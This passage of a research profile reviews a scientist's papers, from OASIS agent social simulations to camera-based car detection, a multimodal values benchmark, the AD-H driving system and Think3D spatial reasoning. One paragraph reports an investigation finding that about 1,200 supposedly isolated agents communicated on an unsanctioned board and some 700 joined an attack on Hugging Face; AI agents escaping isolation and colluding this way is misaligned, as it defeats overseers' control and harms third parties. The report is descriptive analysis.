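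The largest effect in the simulation has no such support. Moving the two added posts to the top of the feed raised engagement to 1.62 actions per step, about seven times the level when they were placed at random. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour the beginning for other reasons. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

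Simulation results can also depend on details unrelated to human behavior, such as the layout of an agent's description. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. Changing the layout without changing the content shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. They did not test OASIS this way, so its results may be more stable or less stable than these. Yang and colleagues tested OASIS with three models, but only on the spread of 28 posts. Ye and colleagues argue that simulations meant to guide policy need the strictest robustness checks.

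Safety training may also make the simulations less realistic. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, agents with such training often drift towards consensus in simulated discussions, unlike the users of real platforms. This is consistent with the polarisation result in OASIS, where all the agents started on the same side and moved further in that direction. But the experiment left out the kind of polarisation people usually worry about, in which two opposing camps move apart.

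A simulation that convincingly matches real behaviour can still mislead. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that agents can sound like the people they represent without making decisions as those people would. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model may reproduce a social pattern because its training text described it, rather than because the agents' interactions produced it. This could well apply to OASIS, since herding and polarisation are both textbook subjects. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend using such simulations to generate hypotheses and to test them before field experiments, which seems about right given the evidence. OASIS can help researchers choose which intervention to try on people, but its results alone are a poor basis for changing a platform.

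The problem matters less when the agents themselves are the subject. *AgentMark* (2026), for instance, used OASIS to test a way of marking agents' behaviour so that others can trace it. The test compared marked and unmarked agents in the same scenarios. The problem also matters somewhat less for the work on collusion, which shows how language-model agents might organise but cannot show how many people they would fool.

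Agents have since coordinated outside simulations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is separate from Zhang's work, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

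## What has Zhang published on vision, driving and spatial reasoning?

Most of Zhang's papers outside PsySafe and OASIS aim to help machines see, drive or reason better. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists eleven works by Zhang up to February 2026. Besides PsySafe and OASIS, two assess how safe or trustworthy models are. These are the technical report *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* and a test of multimodal models against human values, both from early 2024. AD-H, a paper on driving, touches on road safety but not on the kind of attack that PsySafe studied. The other six are about what systems can do.

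### Finding the space that a car fills

The earliest paper on the list, BEV-IO from May 2023, presents a method for detecting the objects around a car using six cameras. Its title page spells the first author's name "Zaibing Zhang", but the university and co-authors match Zaibin Zhang's, and dblp lists the paper under his name.

A camera image is flat, so the detector has to estimate how far away things are. A common method estimates, for each point in the image, the probability that the surface there lies at each of a series of distances. The detector spreads the image's features along the line of sight according to those probabilities, then projects the result onto an overhead map. But a depth estimate locates only the visible surface. A camera behind a van captures only the back doors, so the map stays mostly empty where the rest of the van should be.

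Zaibin Zhang, Yuanhang Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BEV-IO*, added an estimate of occupancy, the probability that a point in space lies inside an object. Nobody had to label these points by hand. The training data already had a box around each object, so a point counts as occupied if it is on the inner side of all six faces. One part of the network learns from these labels, and another learns only from whether the final detections improve. The detector then combines the estimates:

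S = w₁D + w₂O₁ + w₃O₂

D is the depth estimate, O₁ and O₂ are the two occupancy estimates, and the network learns the three weights during training. Another module mixes the image features of points with similar occupancy, so that points on the same object get similar features.

On nuScenes, a collection of about a thousand driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, these changes raised an existing detector's average precision from 35.5% to 36.8% and its overall score from 48.0% to 49.3%, while making it only 0.2% larger. The paper's results don't support the abstract's claim that BEV-IO outperforms the best existing methods. SOLOFusion, which combines images over a longer period, reached 42.7% average precision and an overall score of 53.4% at the same image size. When BEV-IO used that technique too, its results were still lower, at 40.1% and 52.4%.

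### Testing multimodal models against human values

*Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, March 2024) tested whether models that take images are helpful, honest and harmless, a three-part standard that researchers at Anthropic proposed for language models in 2021. Zhang is the fourth of the paper's ten authors. One of the paper's examples is an in-car assistant, which should give reliable directions (helpful), avoid misleading the driver when visibility is poor (honest) and discourage rash or illegal manoeuvres (harmless).

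The test has 1,002 questions, each about one or more images. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's multimodal model, drafted questions, and human annotators rewrote them and based the answer options on real models' replies. The honesty questions cover invented details, unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's mistake). The harmlessness questions cover discrimination, toxicity, illegal activities, privacy and other harms.

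GPT-4V scored above 90% on both honesty and harmlessness but only a little over 60% on helpfulness, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. Google's Gemini Pro scored 38.0% on harmlessness. Most open models scored below 20%, and the best of them in the main results reached 23.7%.

The gap between GPT-4V and the open models may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because Shi and colleagues scored them differently. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro wrote their answers freely, and people judged them. For the open models, Shi and colleagues checked which of three prepared answers the model gave the highest probability. Random choice would score about 33%, so a score below 20% means that the open models tended to give the harmful answers a higher probability. This could be because they lack safety training, or because a refusal is simply less probable as text than a direct reply. Shi and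 colleagues acknowledge that the method may not accurately predict what a model would write.

Comparing two versions of an open model called LAMM avoids this problem, since both were tested in the same way. Further fine-tuning raised the model's helpfulness from 35.0% to 42.9% and its honesty from 38.6% to 51.0%, but lowered its harmlessness from 18.3% to 12.1%. Making a multimodal model more capable can therefore make it less safe, at least on this measure. AD-H and Think3D also fine-tune multimodal models, but neither reports a similar check.

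### A planner and a controller at the wheel

AD-H first appeared in June 2024 with ten authors, including Jing Shao, the corresponding author of PsySafe. A revision from 2025 or later lists seven of the ten, and Shao is not among them. The results below come from the revision.

*AD-H* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) splits the job of following a verbal driving instruction between two agents that communicate through short verbal commands. Earlier systems such as LMDrive used one large multimodal model to turn the instruction directly into a path for the car. Such models learn mostly from text, so they need a lot of extra training on driving data, and they tend to fail when the car gets into an unfamiliar position.

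Suppose the instruction is "turn left at the next intersection". The planner, a multimodal model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, receives the instruction and four images from around the car. As the junction approaches, it produces a command such as "slow down to ensure safety". The controller, a much smaller model with 350 million parameters, receives this command along with the instruction, the images and laser-scanner data. It outputs five points for the car to pass through next, and standard control software converts them into steering and speed. The planner then starts again from new images, and its next command might be to make a slight left turn. In symbols:

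y_t = g(f(x_t, i), x_t, i)

Here i is the instruction, x_t is what the sensors record at step t, f is the planner, g is the controller and y_t is the set of points. Because the planner produces a new command at every step, it can correct an earlier error. In one example, LMDrive oversteered in a left turn and then continued straight across the lane boundary, while AD-H steered back.

Existing datasets had no commands of this middle kind, so Zhang and colleagues derived them from drives that LMDrive's developers had recorded in a simulator. Hand-written rules turned each frame's speed, steering, braking and surroundings into words. For example, if the car was travelling faster than its target speed, the command was to decelerate. The rules use 26 basic phrases, which combine into more than 170 commands. The dataset has 1.15 million frames. Three licensed drivers checked 100 of the commands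 and found 92% of them correct on average.

The main measure is a driving score out of 100. It combines the share of the route that the car completes with an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic offence. The table compares the larger version of AD-H with the best version of LMDrive:

| Test in the simulator | Driving score: LMDrive / AD-H | Infraction score: LMDrive / AD-H |
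|---|---|---|
| Routes over 500 metres | 36.2 / 44.0 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Routes of 150 to 500 metres | 50.6 / 56.1 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Routes under 150 metres | 66.5 / 77.5 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| One long instruction for the whole route | 49.1 / 62.1 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Towns absent from the training data | 46.0 / 59.9 | 0.77 / 0.88 |

AD-H had a better driving score than LMDrive every time, and its smaller version also beat LMDrive on the long routes, scoring 41.1. Still, the larger version completed only 53.2% of the average long route. The paper also lists a third system, BEVDriver, but all nine of its figures are identical to LMDrive's. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how AD-H compares with BEVDriver.

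Much of the improvement came from driving further, and the effect on safety is less clear. In a separate test with a larger controller, adding the verbal commands raised route completion from 65.7% to 90.5% but worsened the infraction score from 0.91 to 0.80. A car that drives further has more chances to hit something, so the worse score may not mean the car drove more carelessly. The number of infractions per kilometre would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report only the overall scores.

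AD-H also stopped for no good reason less often than LMDrive, in 12.5% of episodes on the shortest routes compared with 56.25%. These figures equal 2/16 and 9/16, so the test may have had as few as 16 episodes.

The most obvious obstacle to using AD-H on a road is that it is slow. Each step takes 1.18 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, and the planner takes up 1.15 seconds of that. A car at 50 km/h travels about 16 metres in the time one step takes. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as far from real-time and suggest training a smaller planner or pairing a slow system with a fast one.

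The planner also makes mistakes. People checked samples of the larger planner's commands and found 94.3% of them correct. Zhang and colleagues call for more work on planning that takes account of risk, fallback behaviours and formal safety checks, but AD-H doesn't include these. A safety check could use the verbal commands, because a person or a program can interpret "steer left sharply" more easily than a list of coordinates.

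AD-H is a small multi-agent system whose controller has learned to act on the planner's commands. PsySafe had appeared only five months before AD-H, yet Zhang and colleagues don't test what happens if someone gives the planner a malicious instruction. The driving tests include some misleading input, but they don't report separate results for it.

### From training agents to spatial reasoning

Zhang co-authored four papers in 2025, none as lead author. Three are the papers on training by reward mentioned earlier, including the survey by Guibin Zhang and colleagues. Zaibin Zhang is the fifth of 25 authors in the version of the survey that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. The survey covers more than 500 works and sorts them by the ability that the training improves, such as planning, memory or tool use, and by field of application, such as web search or programming.

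The survey also explains the main training methods. In the oldest, REINFORCE, the model produces several answers, and training makes those with rewards above a baseline more probable and those below it less probable. Later methods differ partly in how they set the baseline.

The fourth paper led more directly to Think3D. In *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 150 papers on how models reason about space and combined nearly 20 existing datasets into a single test with 23 kinds of task. Zhang is the tenth of 18 authors. Models did reasonably well at basic perception but much worse when they had to estimate quantities, combine several viewpoints, follow changes over time or imagine a scene from another position.

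One reason is that the image-processing part of these models usually learns by matching pictures with captions, which rewards capturing the gist of a picture more than exact positions. Yu and colleagues describe several remedies, including adding depth maps as input, a second image processor that specialises in geometry, and external tools. They also consider training with rewards, but note that spatial reasoning often lacks a clear signal of success.

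### Looking around a reconstructed room

Think3D uses external tools and reward-based training, and has no safety component. Zhang is one of its two project leaders, and seven of Zhang's co-authors on the paper had worked on the 2025 review. A revised version, which cites research from June 2026, still lists Dalian as Zhang's only affiliation.

The model starts with a question and several pictures or video frames of a scene. It can call a program named Pi3, which estimates where each camera stood and rebuilds the scene as a cloud of coloured points. The model then requests a new view by choosing one of the original cameras, a horizontal angle, a vertical angle and one of two modes. In the global mode, the tool rotates the whole scene around its centre c, moving each point x to

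x′ = R(x − c) + c

where R is the rotation that the two angles define. In the other mode, the scene stays still and the chosen camera turns on the spot, as a person would look around. The tool returns the new view as an image, and the model can request another or answer the question. By default it has up to three rounds.

In one question, the model must identify what is behind an observer standing where the third picture was taken. It first requests an overhead view of the layout, then views the surroundings from the third camera's position and identifies a door.

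Zhang and colleagues tried Think3D on large commercial models without any extra training. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 977 multiple-choice questions, which provide the clear signal that Yu and colleagues had found lacking. The model attempts each question eight times. An attempt earns 1 point for the right answer and 1 for the correct format, and nothing for its choice of views. The training method, GRPO, then compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

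A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose all eight attempts have the correct format but only two have the right answer. Their rewards are 2, 2 and six 1s, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two right attempts get a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the views and reasoning in the right attempts more likely. For the first 50 steps, the model mostly learned to request fewer views, and its accuracy fell. It then gradually used the tool more, and its accuracy rose.

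The three tests were MindCube, which asks about scenes from a few viewpoints, a small version of VSI-Bench, which uses video, and the part of BLINK that compares two views. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with Think3D:

| Model | MindCube | VSI-Bench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 / 55.3 | 48.2 / 51.1 | 36.8 / 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.1 / 60.3 | 45.2 / 51.6 | 47.4 / 50.4 |
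| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.8 / 27.3 | 38.3 / 39.1 | 47.9 / 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 30.0 / 33.6 | 33.4 / 45.4 | 46.1 / 53.4 |

Think3D's most convincing result is a 20-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MindCube, but this does not make it the best method. Two other systems that give models spatial tools, GCA (co-authored by Shao) and pySpatial, scored 64.2% and 63.7% on that benchmark.

GPT-4.1's gain of 27 points on BLINK is harder to interpret. The task is to choose which of two ways the camera moved, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 scored below that on its own, which suggests that it often confused the two directions. The reconstruction alone raised its score only to 41.2%, but letting the model rotate the scene relative to a particular camera raised the score to 55.5%. A fixed point of reference probably reduced much of the confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained close to chance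 even with Think3D.

The small model's results also look better than they are. After training, using Think3D raised the model's VSI-Bench score by 12 points, but the training had made the model worse at answering without the tool. Compared with the original model without the tool, the gain was about 7 points. On BLINK, a model given ordinary reward training, apparently without the 3D tool, scored 52.4%, only one point below the model that had learned to explore.
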